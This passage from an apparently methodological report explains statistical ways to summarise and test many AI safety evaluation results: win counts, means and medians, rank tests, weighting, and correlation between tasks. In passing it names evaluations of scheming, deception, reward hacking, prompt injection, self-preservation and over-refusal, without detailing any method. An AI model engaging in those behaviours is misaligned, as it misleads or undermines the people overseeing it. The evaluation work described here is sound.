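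P(X = k) = Σ_A [ Π_{i in A} p_i × Π_{i not in A} (1 − p_i) ]

where the sum runs over every set A of k tasks that could be the true wins. This is the Poisson-binomial distribution, which becomes the ordinary binomial when all the p_i are equal. Since 53 tasks have far too many such sets to list, Corani and Benavoli simulate the coins 100,000 times and record how often each total occurs. They declare one model better if the probability that it truly wins more than half the tasks exceeds 0.95.

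OpenAI's 13 effects come without standard errors, so to illustrate the method we assume one of 3 points for every task and a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible in advance. The probability that the treated model is truly better is then almost 1 on impossible coding, where it gained 21.8 points, 0.53 on anti-scheming, which the sign test counts as a full win, and 0.46 on chain-of-thought deception, the only loss. The expected number of true wins is 10.8, below the 12 observed. The probability that the treated model is truly better on at least 12 of the 13 tasks is only 28 per cent, but the probability that it is better on more than half exceeds 99.9 per cent (own calculations).

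Lacoste and colleagues report that their test was more reliable than the sign test in experiments. Corani and Benavoli compared their version of the Poisson-binomial method with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the effects by size. They measured accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits a data set into training and testing parts. With ten rounds of cross-validation on each data set, their version was generally better at detecting real differences. With a single round, which gives noisier estimates, it was generally worse.

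The Poisson-binomial count does badly with noisy estimates because it calculates each p_i without using the other tasks. Suppose the treated model wins all 13 tasks, each by half a standard error. Every p_i is then 0.69, and the probability of more than six true wins is 0.93, just short of the threshold. For the same results, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.0002 (own calculations). The sign test is the better guide in this case because 13 small leads in the same direction make it more likely that each lead is real. The Poisson-binomial count will therefore be too cautious for a table with many tasks and few items per task.

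It also assumes the tasks are independent, as the sign test does, and it doesn't account for the size of the effects. In the example with 50 tiny wins and three grave losses, enough items would bring all 50 probabilities close to 1, and the count would still be about 50 of 53. Corani and Benavoli also point out that the conclusion applies only to the data sets tested, not to the population they came from.

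### When to rely on a win count

A sign test on independent tasks chosen in advance is legitimate evidence that the treated model tends to do better, if it counts every win, statistically significant or not. It is most valuable when the tasks' scales are so different that a mean would be hard to interpret, and when no loss is serious enough to outweigh the wins. *Vote Counting Is Dead (Except When It Isn’t)*, a blog post about ecology, would allow vote counts in only a few cases, such as descriptive summaries and binary outcomes from very similar studies. It rules them out as evidence of how strong an effect is or whether it will occur elsewhere. That is right about strength, but too strict about direction when every win is counted.

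A win count can estimate the probability of winning. According to Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, Lacoste and colleagues define one algorithm as better than another if it has a more than even chance of producing the better model on a task drawn from a given kind. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) similarly argues that the probability of winning a future data set is a natural measure of performance. If the tasks were a random and independent sample, 12 wins of 13 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 99.8 per cent for this probability, and 44 of 53 would give 70 to 92 per cent (own calculations). These intervals still describe a single pair of models, but they are more informative than the p-values because they show that OpenAI's result is compatible with the treated model doing no better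 on nearly a third of such tasks.

A developer who reports a win count should also report each task's effect and standard error, the rule for ties, and the numbers of significant gains and losses. The developer should name each task that got worse and say by how much, so readers can judge whether any loss matters more than the wins. In OpenAI's study, the three significant regressions deserve a closer look than the 14 wins that were not significant.

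If the developer has trained several pairs of models, the share of runs won on each task is also worth reporting. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends a criterion of this kind for a single task. One algorithm must beat the other often enough across random seeds and data splits, and the result must also be statistically significant. The treated model might win one task in five runs out of five and another in only three, but a single run would probably have recorded both as wins.

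## Mean, median and rank-based summaries of the effect

A win count gives the direction of the effects but not their size. To say how much safer the treated model is, a developer has to reduce the per-task effects to a single number. The best number depends on what the developer needs to know.

### What each average estimates

The mean is the right summary when total harm matters. Suppose that a model meets two kinds of risky situation. One arises in 1 of every 100 conversations, and the intervention lowers the failure rate there from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The other arises in 1 of every 10,000, and the failure rate falls from 40 per cent to 20. In a million conversations, failures of the common kind fall from 200 to 20 and failures of the rare kind from 40 to 20 (invented figures, own calculations). The drop of 1.8 points therefore prevents nine times as many failures as the drop of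 20 points. In general, total harm calls for a weighted mean,

d_w = Σ w_j d_j, with Σ w_j = 1

where w_j is proportional to how often users meet situation j, multiplied by how bad a failure there is. If each rare failure did ten times as much damage as a common one, the rare situation would account for slightly more than half of the benefit. The ordinary mean is the special case in which every task has the same exposure and the same severity, which is seldom true of a set of safety evaluations.

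The median is the effect on a typical task, with as many tasks above it as below. It suits a researcher who has no basis for choosing weights and wants to know whether a training method tends to help. It is a poor guide to total harm, because it ignores the size of the largest losses.

A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the tasks at each end and averages the rest. When that share is a quarter, it is called the interquartile mean. For the 13 effects from the check on refusals, a quarter is 3.25 tasks, which we round down to three. The remaining seven effects range from 1.6 to 8.9 points and average 5.0. Trimming nothing gives the mean and trimming all but the middle task gives the median, so the method is a compromise between the two, but its value need not lie between theirs. Here it is below both the mean of 6.1 and the median of 5.4 (own calculations).

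A gap between the mean and median can show that a few unusual results are shifting the mean. The mean of the 13 effects is higher than the median because of one task, impossible coding, and falls to 4.8 points without it (own calculation). For the model trained on health conversations alone, Jagadeesh and colleagues report a mean gain of 11.3 points and a median of 12.6, because the weakest results pulled the mean down.

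### The paired t-test

The usual test for a mean is the paired t-test, which compares the average effect with the spread of the effects across tasks. For the 13 effects, in points (own calculations):

1. The effects add up to 79.5, so their mean is 79.5/13 = 6.12.
2. Their standard deviation is 6.22.
3. The standard error of the mean is 6.22/√13 = 1.72.
4. The test statistic t is the mean divided by its standard error, or about 3.5.
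5. If the true mean were zero, t would follow Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails. The two-sided p-value is 0.004.

In that distribution, 95 per cent of values lie within 2.18 of zero, so the confidence interval is 6.12 ± 2.18 × 1.72, or about 2.4 to 9.9 points.

This interval applies to tasks of this kind in general, because its standard error is calculated from the differences between tasks. If each effect had a standard error of 3 points, as we assumed earlier, the interval for these two models on these 13 tasks alone would be 4.5 to 7.7 (own calculation). Neither interval accounts for chance variation in training that affects all the tasks together.

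A very large gain on one task can make a t-test less significant. Suppose the gain on impossible coding had been 60 points instead of 21.8, with everything else the same. The mean would rise to 9.1 points, but the standard error would rise to 4.4, and the p-value would go from 0.004 to 0.06, so the better result would no longer be significant. Deleting the task from the actual data would raise t from 3.5 to 3.9 (own calculations).

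The p-value is also exact only if the effects are normally distributed. Demšar says that about 30 tasks are needed to drop this assumption, and that with fewer tasks, normality tests have little power to detect that it is wrong.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. The analyst sorts the effects by size without regard to sign and numbers them from the smallest up, giving tied effects the average of their ranks:

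| Effect | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.6 | 21.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The ranks of the gains add up to 89 and the ranks of the losses to 2. If the intervention did nothing, each rank would be as likely to belong to a loss as to a gain, which makes 8,192 equally likely patterns. The ranks of the losses add up to 2 or less in only three of them: no losses, a loss only at rank 1, or a loss only at rank 2. The probability is 3/8,192, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.0007 (own calculations).

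The sign test gave a p-value of 0.003 for the same results. The Wilcoxon test gave a lower one because the one loss is tiny. If that loss had been the largest of the 13 effects, the Wilcoxon p-value would have been 0.02, while the sign test would still have given 0.003 (own calculations). In Demšar's comparison of two decision-tree programs, the sign test just misses significance if the ties are split, but the Wilcoxon test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and with 14 data sets the smaller sum must be 21 or less.

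The estimate that corresponds to the signed-rank test is the pseudomedian, or Hodges–Lehmann estimate. It is the median of the averages of all pairs of effects, including each effect paired with itself. Thirteen effects give 91 such averages, of which 89 are positive and 2 are negative. These counts equal the test's two rank sums, as they do for any set of effects without ties or zeros, which is why this median is the estimate that matches the test. Here it is 5.25 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.8 to 9.9 (own calculations).

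If the true effects are spread symmetrically around their centre, the mean, median and pseudomedian are equal and the Wilcoxon test applies to all three. If the effects are skewed, the three can differ, and a significant result is evidence about the pseudomedian alone. For example, if the treated model loses 1 point on 60 per cent of tasks and gains 10 points on the other 40 per cent, the median effect is −1 but the pseudomedian is 4.5. With enough tasks, the test will therefore favour an intervention that makes most tasks worse. It can also favour one that does harm on average. In the earlier example with 50 gains of 0.2 points and three losses of 30, the mean effect is −1.5 points, but the Wilcoxon p-value is below one in a million in the treated model's favour (own calculations).

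### The case against averaging

Demšar considers averages over data sets mostly meaningless. Scores on different problems may not be comparable, and if they aren't, their average has no meaning. One extreme result can outweigh many ordinary ones. With few data sets, the t-test also relies on an assumption nobody can check. Demšar does allow averages over closely related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals. When problems are not closely related, we would usually prefer a classifier that does well on as many as possible to one that makes up for failures with one excellent result.

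That preference is reasonable when failures are about equally serious everywhere, as they more or less are for programs that classify irises and mushrooms. It is much less reasonable for safety, where one kind of failure may matter more than all the others together, so a summary that ignores the size of effects may omit the most important result. Ranking doesn't avoid the problem of commensurability either. To rank a gain of 5.4 points on a mental health rubric above a gain of 2.3 on a misalignment test, an analyst must assume that points on the two scales are comparable. Only the win count avoids that assumption. Demšar's argument is a good reason to distrust an average of unlike scores, but the better remedy is to convert the effects to a meaningful unit before averaging them.

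### Points, odds and standardised effects

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The table compares the two invented reductions in failure rate from the start of this section (own calculations).

| Measure of improvement | 40% to 20% | 2% to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 20 | 1.8 |
| Old rate divided by new rate | 2 | 10 |
| Fall in log odds | 0.98 | 2.32 |
| Fall in standard deviations of an item | 0.45 | 0.17 |

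The odds of a failure are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The 40 per cent rate improves more in percentage points, while the 2 per cent rate improves more in odds.

For total harm, percentage points are the right unit, because multiplying them by exposure gives a number of failures. Explicit weights can give rare failures the attention they deserve, without a switch to log odds. Log odds are more useful for carrying a result over to a setting with a different base rate. Safety tests often use prompts chosen to provoke failures, so a failure rate of 40 per cent in a test may correspond to 0.1 per cent in ordinary use. If the intervention divides the odds by the same factor in both settings, which would need to be tested, a fall from 40 to 20 per cent in the test implies a fall from 0.1 to about 0.04 per cent in ordinary use (own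 calculation).

A standardised effect is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and the analyst has to choose which standard deviation to use. The table uses the standard deviation of single items. The alternative is to divide by the spread of scores among many models, which gives more weight to tasks on which models usually differ little. In their study of how alignment evaluations correlate across 13 OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues standardise this way so that each evaluation contributes equally, but they report their headline gain in percentage points.

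Longjohn and colleagues describe another approach, which rescales each task to run from 0 to 1:

(raw score − low) / (high − low)

The low end might be the score of random guessing, but a natural high end is often harder to find. If the analyst takes both ends from the observed scores, adding one very bad model stretches the range and shrinks the differences between the other models on that task.

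The ranking of tasks by relative change can depend on whether we count successes or failures. Demšar mentions dividing each difference by the average of the two scores, to allow for problems of different difficulty. This gives 0.84 for deceptive tool use, where the score rose from 0.050 to 0.122, and 0.13 for emotional reliance, where it rose from 0.874 to 1.000. If we count failures instead, the values are 0.08 and 2.0, so emotional reliance now has the larger change (own calculations). Log odds avoid this reversal because counting failures changes only their sign.

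### Floors and ceilings

Log odds have no finite value at 0 or 1, and perfect scores are common in safety testing. A standard fix adds half an item to both the success and failure counts before taking logarithms, but the result then depends on how many items the task had. The gain on emotional reliance would be 3.4 in log odds with 100 items and 5.7 with 1,000, while the next largest of the 13 gains is 1.2 (own calculations, treating scores as proportions). An average of log odds would therefore mainly reflect the size of one test. Summaries based on order are much safer here, because the median task is the mental health evaluation on either scale and the Wilcoxon rank sums are still 89 and 2.

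Measuring the effect in percentage points creates the opposite problem. A model that starts at 0.874 can gain at most 12.6 points, however good the intervention is, so tasks near the ceiling pull the mean towards zero. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the same problem with failure rates at the floor. Reflection AI tested 13 open models on prepared situations in which the next step would be an unsafe action, and eight of them, including its own model Beam, complied 0.0 per cent of the time. In a second test, a simulated user put the models under pressure over several turns, and the same eight complied at rates from 4.4 to 37.0 per cent. An intervention that took one of these eight from 37.0 to 4.4 per cent in the second test would have shown no effect in the first.

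An observed success rate of zero does not mean the true rate is zero, as Reflection AI notes about its results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. No attack succeeded against two of the models in 949 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (own calculation). When scores reach a floor or a ceiling, the most useful response is to add more items and make them harder. If that isn't possible, the developer can list the task with its two raw scores and state how much room for improvement the baseline left.

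### Summaries from reinforcement learning

Researchers working on game-playing agents faced many of these problems earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers summarise results on sets of Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two agents scored above 50 on a single game, James Bond. In a set of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play on all the others (own calculation).

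Researchers had often used the median to avoid this, but it turned out to be very noisy. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games. Researchers commonly used three to five runs, and experts considered 20 or 30 ample, but the median became reliable only after 50 to 100. They tested this by comparing an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25 per cent increase with the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10 per cent increase took 100. The median is also a crude measure of overall performance, since an agent could score zero on almost half the games without lowering it.

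Their preferred summary is the interquartile mean, calculated from all runs on all games together. It needed far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvements, and outliers hardly affected it. But it summarises each algorithm's scores rather than the differences between two algorithms, and with a trimmed mean the two approaches can give different results. On the 13 tasks, the interquartile mean of the treated model's scores is 3.6 points above the baseline's, whereas the interquartile mean of the per-task effects is 5.0 points (own calculations). The results differ because the two calculations trim different tasks, and only the ordinary mean always gives the same result both ways.

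The interquartile mean has a more serious fault for safety because it leaves out the worst quarter of the results, where a dangerous side effect would appear. A developer can use it to check that a few extreme gains do not account for the whole average, but it should not be the main result.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other, averaged over tasks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several published improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of beating the algorithm they were compared with. Like a win count, the measure doesn't reflect the size of the difference. With one run per model, it equals the share of tasks won, here 12 of 13.

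Another of their measures, the optimality gap, is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, so gains beyond the target don't count. It suits a developer who has a required level of safety. With a target of 0.9 on each of the 13 tasks, the average shortfall drops from 41.3 points to 35.9, which is an improvement of 5.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the mean (own calculation). Most of the difference between the two improvements comes from emotional reliance, where the baseline was already close to the target.

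Any single summary number loses information, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms depended on which one they used. They therefore suggest plotting a performance profile, an idea from the testing of optimisation software, which shows the share of runs above each possible score. Effects can be plotted the same way. Of the 13 effects, 12 are above zero, 11 above 1 point, seven above 5, two above 10 and one above 20. The height of the curve at zero is the share of wins, and the median is where the curve crosses one half. For a table of 53 tasks, the curve takes up no more space than a bar chart of averages, and it shows how many of the gains are large.

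### Weighting tasks and categories

A simple average over evaluations weights each topic by the number of evaluations that cover it, so a collection with five health evaluations and one on reward hacking gives health five times the weight. Many developers average within categories first to avoid this. In one of its agent tests, Reflection AI averages ten attempts at each scenario, then the scenarios within each of 11 harm categories, then the categories. Each category has ten scenarios, so the extra step changes little in this test, but it makes a large difference when categories are unequal in size.

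For the 13 tasks, the average of the category means depends a lot on how we group the tasks. Suppose we put five tasks under health, four under deception and scheming, three under general conduct (misalignment, unnecessary clarification and Model Spec compliance) and impossible coding alone in a fourth category. The category means are 7.3, 2.1, 4.3 and 21.8 points, and their average is 8.9. If we instead count impossible coding as deception, because it measures reward hacking, there are three categories and the average falls to 5.9 (own calculations). Both groupings are sensible. A category with one task is a warning sign, because that task counts as much as all five health tasks together.

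Weighting categories equally is also a judgement about severity. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in conversation, averaged over 15 categories. Its rate is lowest for biological weapons (83.3 per cent) and highest for adult sexual content (96.0 per cent). Another open model, Muse Glimmer, averages 85.7 per cent over the same categories. However, it does better than Beam on the three categories that concern biological, chemical, and radiological or nuclear weapons, averaging 88.1 per cent to Beam's 85.8. Beam is ahead overall unless those three categories together carry more than about two thirds of the weight (own calculations), as some readers would want them to.

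Reflection AI sensibly reports how often the model answers harmless requests (81.5 per cent) separately instead of including it in the average. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent in relative terms while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent. An average of the two changes would have been close to zero and would have hidden a large change in behaviour.

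Weights affect the uncertainty as well. Longjohn and colleagues give the variance of a weighted average as

Var(Σ w_j Y_j) = Σ w_j² Var(Y_j) + 2 Σ_{j<k} w_j w_k Cov(Y_j, Y_k)

where Y_j is the result on task j. The second part is zero if the tasks are independent. Because the weights are squared, concentrating them is costly. With 13 independent effects, each with a standard error of 3 points, equal weights give the mean a standard error of 0.8. Giving half the weight to one task raises it to 1.6 (own calculations).

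Under equal weights, the smallest task can also contribute most of the uncertainty in the average. Longjohn and colleagues simulate two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. One model is better, but only on the smallest task, and the interval for the difference between the averages includes zero. About 97 per cent of the variance comes from the 200 questions in that task (own calculation). Weighting each task by its number of questions would make the average more precise, but the largest task would then count a hundred times as much as the smallest, only because it has more questions. It is better to keep the weights that match the purpose of the average and add questions to the small task.

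### Choosing before the results are known

The summaries above range from 3.6 to 8.9 points for the same 13 effects, and a developer could defend any of them. A developer who calculates them all before choosing which to report will tend to choose a high one. The choice of summary therefore belongs in a plan written before testing, along with the scale, the weights and the grouping into categories.

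The plan should start from the decision the result will inform. If the developer is deciding whether to release a model, total harm matters, so the headline should be a mean in percentage points, weighted by rough estimates of exposure and severity. Because these estimates will be uncertain, it helps to state a second set of weights in advance and check whether the conclusion still holds. For OpenAI's study, the second set could give all the weight to the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, since they may best represent what users ask. This would lower the mean gain from 9.1 points to 3.6.

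The median is the better main summary if the aim is to learn whether a method tends to help and no set of task weights is defensible. The Wilcoxon test and its interval can accompany it if points on different tasks are roughly comparable; otherwise, the sign test is the fallback. For tasks with failure rates below a few per cent, the plan should also include the ratio of the failure rates with and without the method, since a fall from 2 to 0.2 per cent is hard to see among gains of 10 or 20 points.

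The developer should report both the mean and the median, whatever headline figure it chooses, because both are easy to calculate and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the individual tasks. If the mean and median have opposite signs, no rule about averages can settle whether the intervention works, and someone has to decide whether the few large effects matter more than the many small ones.

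## Dependence among tasks

The sign test, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test all assume that results on different tasks are independent, but results on safety tasks rarely are. Two evaluations may use the same prompts, one language model may grade a dozen evaluations, and a model that becomes more honest will probably improve on every test of honesty. Such dependence can make a result look far more certain than it is.

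### Shared errors, linked effects and cross-model correlations

Researchers use the word "correlation" for three different things in this setting, and each matters for different tests.

Tasks share errors when they use the same items or the same grader. Suppose two tasks use the same 400 prompts, one scoring the answers for honesty and the other for caution. If those prompts happen to suit the treated model, both gains will be overestimated. Shared errors weaken even the narrowest claim, that these two checkpoints differ on these tasks. For 13 effects with a standard error of 3 points each, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of errors raises the standard error of the mean from 0.8 to 1.8 points (own calculation). A grader with a consistent preference, such as for long answers, is a bigger problem. If the training made answers longer, every task with that grader would show a gain, and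 no standard error would reflect the grader's bias.

Tasks have linked effects when their true effects rise and fall together, usually because they test the same behaviour. Linked effects do not undermine a claim about a fixed list of tasks, because the average gap over 53 named tasks is the same however the tasks are related, and each task's p-value remains valid. But they invalidate the t-test and the Wilcoxon test as evidence about similar tasks in general, because both tests treat the tasks as independent draws from a wider set.

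Whether dependence among tasks invalidates the sign test depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the two models behave identically on every task, then any difference in their scores is measurement noise, and the test is valid as long as the errors are independent. But two separately trained models almost never behave identically, so we learn little by rejecting that hypothesis. A more useful null hypothesis is that the models differ, but the differences were as likely to favour one as the other. Under this hypothesis, a model that happens to be more honest wins all the honesty tests together, which makes the sign test's p-value too small. Luck in training that affects all tasks also makes the p-value too small.

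Cross-model correlation is the extent to which, across many models, those that score well on one task also score well on another. It describes scores rather than the effects of an intervention, and none of the tests above assumes that it is zero. Researchers publish it more often than other kinds of dependence because it requires only a table of scores for existing models. Measuring directly whether effects are linked would require many interventions or many repeated training runs.

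If we draw two models at random from a population and subtract one model's scores from the other's, the differences on two tasks have the same correlation as the scores. A published cross-model correlation therefore describes how score changes would correlate across tasks if a developer replaced the baseline with another model picked at random from the study.

A safety intervention is very different from a change of model, so the published figure is only a rough guide to how closely the intervention's effects on different evaluations are linked. The treated model and the baseline have the same size and starting point, so comparing them mostly cancels out the differences in general ability that link many scores across models. That would make the published figure too high. But training that rewards fifteen traits at once may move more evaluations together than changing the model does, which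 would make the figure too low.

### The effective number of tasks

The effective number of tasks is the number of independent tasks that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. To derive it, suppose that each of N effects has variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

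Var(d̄) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The mean of n independent effects has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the pairs have different correlations, the formula still holds with ρ as their average.

Jagadeesh and colleagues report an average cross-model correlation (ρ) of 0.107 among alignment evaluations. With n = 53 tasks, the effective number of tasks, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), is 53/6.56, or about 8. A correlation that most people would call weak removes more than four fifths of the apparent evidence because it applies across 1,378 pairs of tasks. Adding tasks hardly helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 9.3 here (own calculations).

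The t-test also uses a standard deviation that is too small, because a component common to all tasks, like run luck, doesn't add to the spread between effects. For equally correlated normal effects, the correct standard error is the usual one multiplied by √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ)]. For the 13 effects from the check on refusals, with ρ = 0.107, that factor is 1.6. The p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.047, and the interval for the mean widens from 2.4–9.9 points to 0.1–12.1 (own calculations).

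Win counts suffer less, because two correlated effects can still have opposite signs. If two effects are jointly normal and centred on zero, they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the correlation between the two results is

ρ_sign = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

With ρ = 0.107, the correlation between signs is only 0.068, and the effective number of tasks for a win count is about 12.

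The sign test then changes as follows (own calculations):

1. With no overall advantage, the treated model should win 26.5 of 53 tasks on average. It won 44, which is 17.5 more.
2. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation of the win count would be √53/2, or 3.6.
3. Correlation multiplies this by √(1 + 52 × 0.068), or 2.1, which gives 7.8.
4. The result is therefore 2.25 standard deviations from expectation instead of 4.8, and the two-sided p-value rises from about one in a million to about 0.02.

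The treated model would need about 42 wins for significance at the 0.05 level, compared with 35 if the tasks were independent.

This calculation is rough. It uses a cross-model correlation to answer a question about effects, and that correlation comes from a different set of evaluations that overlaps with the 53. It also assumes equal variances and a normal distribution for the win count. Other approximations give similar answers. The p-value is again about 0.02 if one shared normal factor causes all the correlation, and 0.04 if we treat the result as 10 wins in 12 independent tasks (own calculations). The value of ρ matters much more than the choice of approximation, and published values differ widely.

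### Five measurements that disagree

The average correlation of 0.107 comes from 33 alignment evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues ran on 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' rankings. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the scores 10,000 times, and 95 per cent of the resulting averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. This rules out an average of zero for these models but does not give a confidence interval around 0.107. Each pair's correlation is also based on only 13 models.

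The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent in shuffled data. Correlations varied widely between pairs of tests. Two tests of whether a model notices missing information correlated strongly, as did two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not.

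*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found far more agreement between behaviours, using a broader range of models. It tested 24 models from nine providers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95 per cent of the correlations were positive. The first component explained 60.2 per cent of the variance and the second only 7.8 per cent. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to the general factor in human intelligence research. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with it, and the correlation was weak. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours, and that the pattern could arise because developers who train for one kind of good behaviour usually train for the others too.

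Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found several factors in models' safety benchmark results. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. They applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, 134 of which had complete enough data for factor analysis. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77 per cent: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm. Truthfulness and strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

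Their results also include strong negative correlations. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but each had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An intervention that only made a model refuse more often would tend to raise its scores on both refusal benchmarks and lower its score on OR-Bench-Hard. Because negative correlations offset positive ones, the average correlation can be low even when some benchmarks are near-duplicates.

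A shared label is weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 with usable rankings. Safety benchmarks labelled with the same concept, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly, and some pairs correlated negatively. When Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks into those scored by a language model and all others, a shared scoring method strongly predicted correlation, but a shared concept did not predict it at all. Tests of gender bias and race bias from the same benchmark also agreed more closely than two tests of gender bias from different benchmarks.

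The lowest figure comes from tests of AI agents. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models on four benchmarks: one on harmful tasks, two on prompt injection and one on breaking rules to meet a target. The rankings conflicted sharply. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on harmful tasks and the safest on AgentDojo, one of the injection benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often but failed every AgentDojo attack.

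Li and colleagues summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete data. For m rankings without ties, the average Spearman correlation ρ is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). A W of 0.10 from four benchmarks therefore corresponds to an average ρ of about −0.2, and unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average (own calculations, ignoring ties).

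This is weak evidence that agent-safety tasks are independent. Ten of the 11 models tied at zero on the other injection benchmark, InjecAgent, so it barely ranked them. The average also can't hold across a long table of tasks, because the average correlation among 53 tasks cannot be lower than −1/52. Within AgentDojo, the models ranked in nearly the same order in four of the five simulated workplaces, with Kendall correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. A developer who entered those four as separate tasks would have little more evidence than if they had entered one.

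### Why the figures differ

The choice of models may explain much of the gap between 0.107 and 0.54. Petrova and Burden included small open models and the best commercial ones, with average scores from 2.92 to 4.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, while OpenAI tested only its own models. When models differ widely in overall quality, the better ones tend to score higher on every task, which raises all the correlations. If each score is the sum of a shared factor and an independent task-specific part, a correlation of 0.54 would fall to about 0.12 in a group of models with a third of the spread in the shared factor and the same spread in the task-specific part (own calculation). The gap could therefore arise even if the behaviours were related in the same way in both studies.

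Scoring also differed. In Petrova and Burden's study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored every answer on the same five-point scale. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on 50 scenarios, but it often disagreed with the raters about which faults an answer had. Any bias in its scoring that applied to all 37 behaviours would raise the correlations among them. The finding by Desai and colleagues makes this a serious possibility, although free-text answers may also have something in common that multiple-choice answers lack.

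General capability accounts for part of the correlation in both studies. Petrova and Burden's general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with a capability index. If capability affects the behaviours only through that factor, removing capability's effect would lower the average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36 (own calculation). When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that capability predicted, the average correlation in their study fell from 0.107 to 0.063.

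The table applies these figures to OpenAI's 44 wins in 53 tasks (own calculations, with the same approximation as before).

| Correlation | Origin | Effective number for a mean | Effective number for a win count | Sign test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent tasks | 53 | 53 | 0.000001 |
| 0.063 | Jagadeesh and colleagues, without capability | 12 | 17 | 0.006 |
| 0.107 | Jagadeesh and colleagues | 8 | 12 | 0.02 |
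| 0.54 | Petrova and Burden | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The normal approximation is poor in the last row, where a calculation with one shared factor gives 0.4. That row also resembles the earlier example of luck in training, where the invented standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.55 between tasks.

The two middle rows are the more plausible guide to OpenAI's comparison because they come from similar models and a variety of graders. Based on those rows, the 44 wins are respectable evidence of a general advantage, though the probability of getting that many without one is much higher than one in a million. Different teams built many of the 53 evaluations, but their tests can still measure the same behaviour.

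Jagadeesh and colleagues offer the correlations as support for their hypothesis about broad traits. If they are right, training one trait should help on many tasks, which would make the result important. But the 44 wins would then be less impressive, because they would be closer to a few observations of those traits than to 44 separate successes.

### Grouping tasks into clusters

An analyst can put related tasks into clusters and treat only the clusters as independent, instead of assuming one correlation for all pairs. The analyst should first group tasks that share items or graders, then those that test the same behaviour, and fix the groups before seeing any effects. Task names are not enough to decide the groups, as the two reward-hacking tests show. Correlations between tasks across models can help, preferably from models similar to those in the comparison.

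The text of the prompts can also help identify dependent tasks. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, addressed the same problem among items within a benchmark. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped neighbouring prompts into clusters. Their Bayesian model does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It gives all prompts in a cluster the same success rate and weights the clusters equally.

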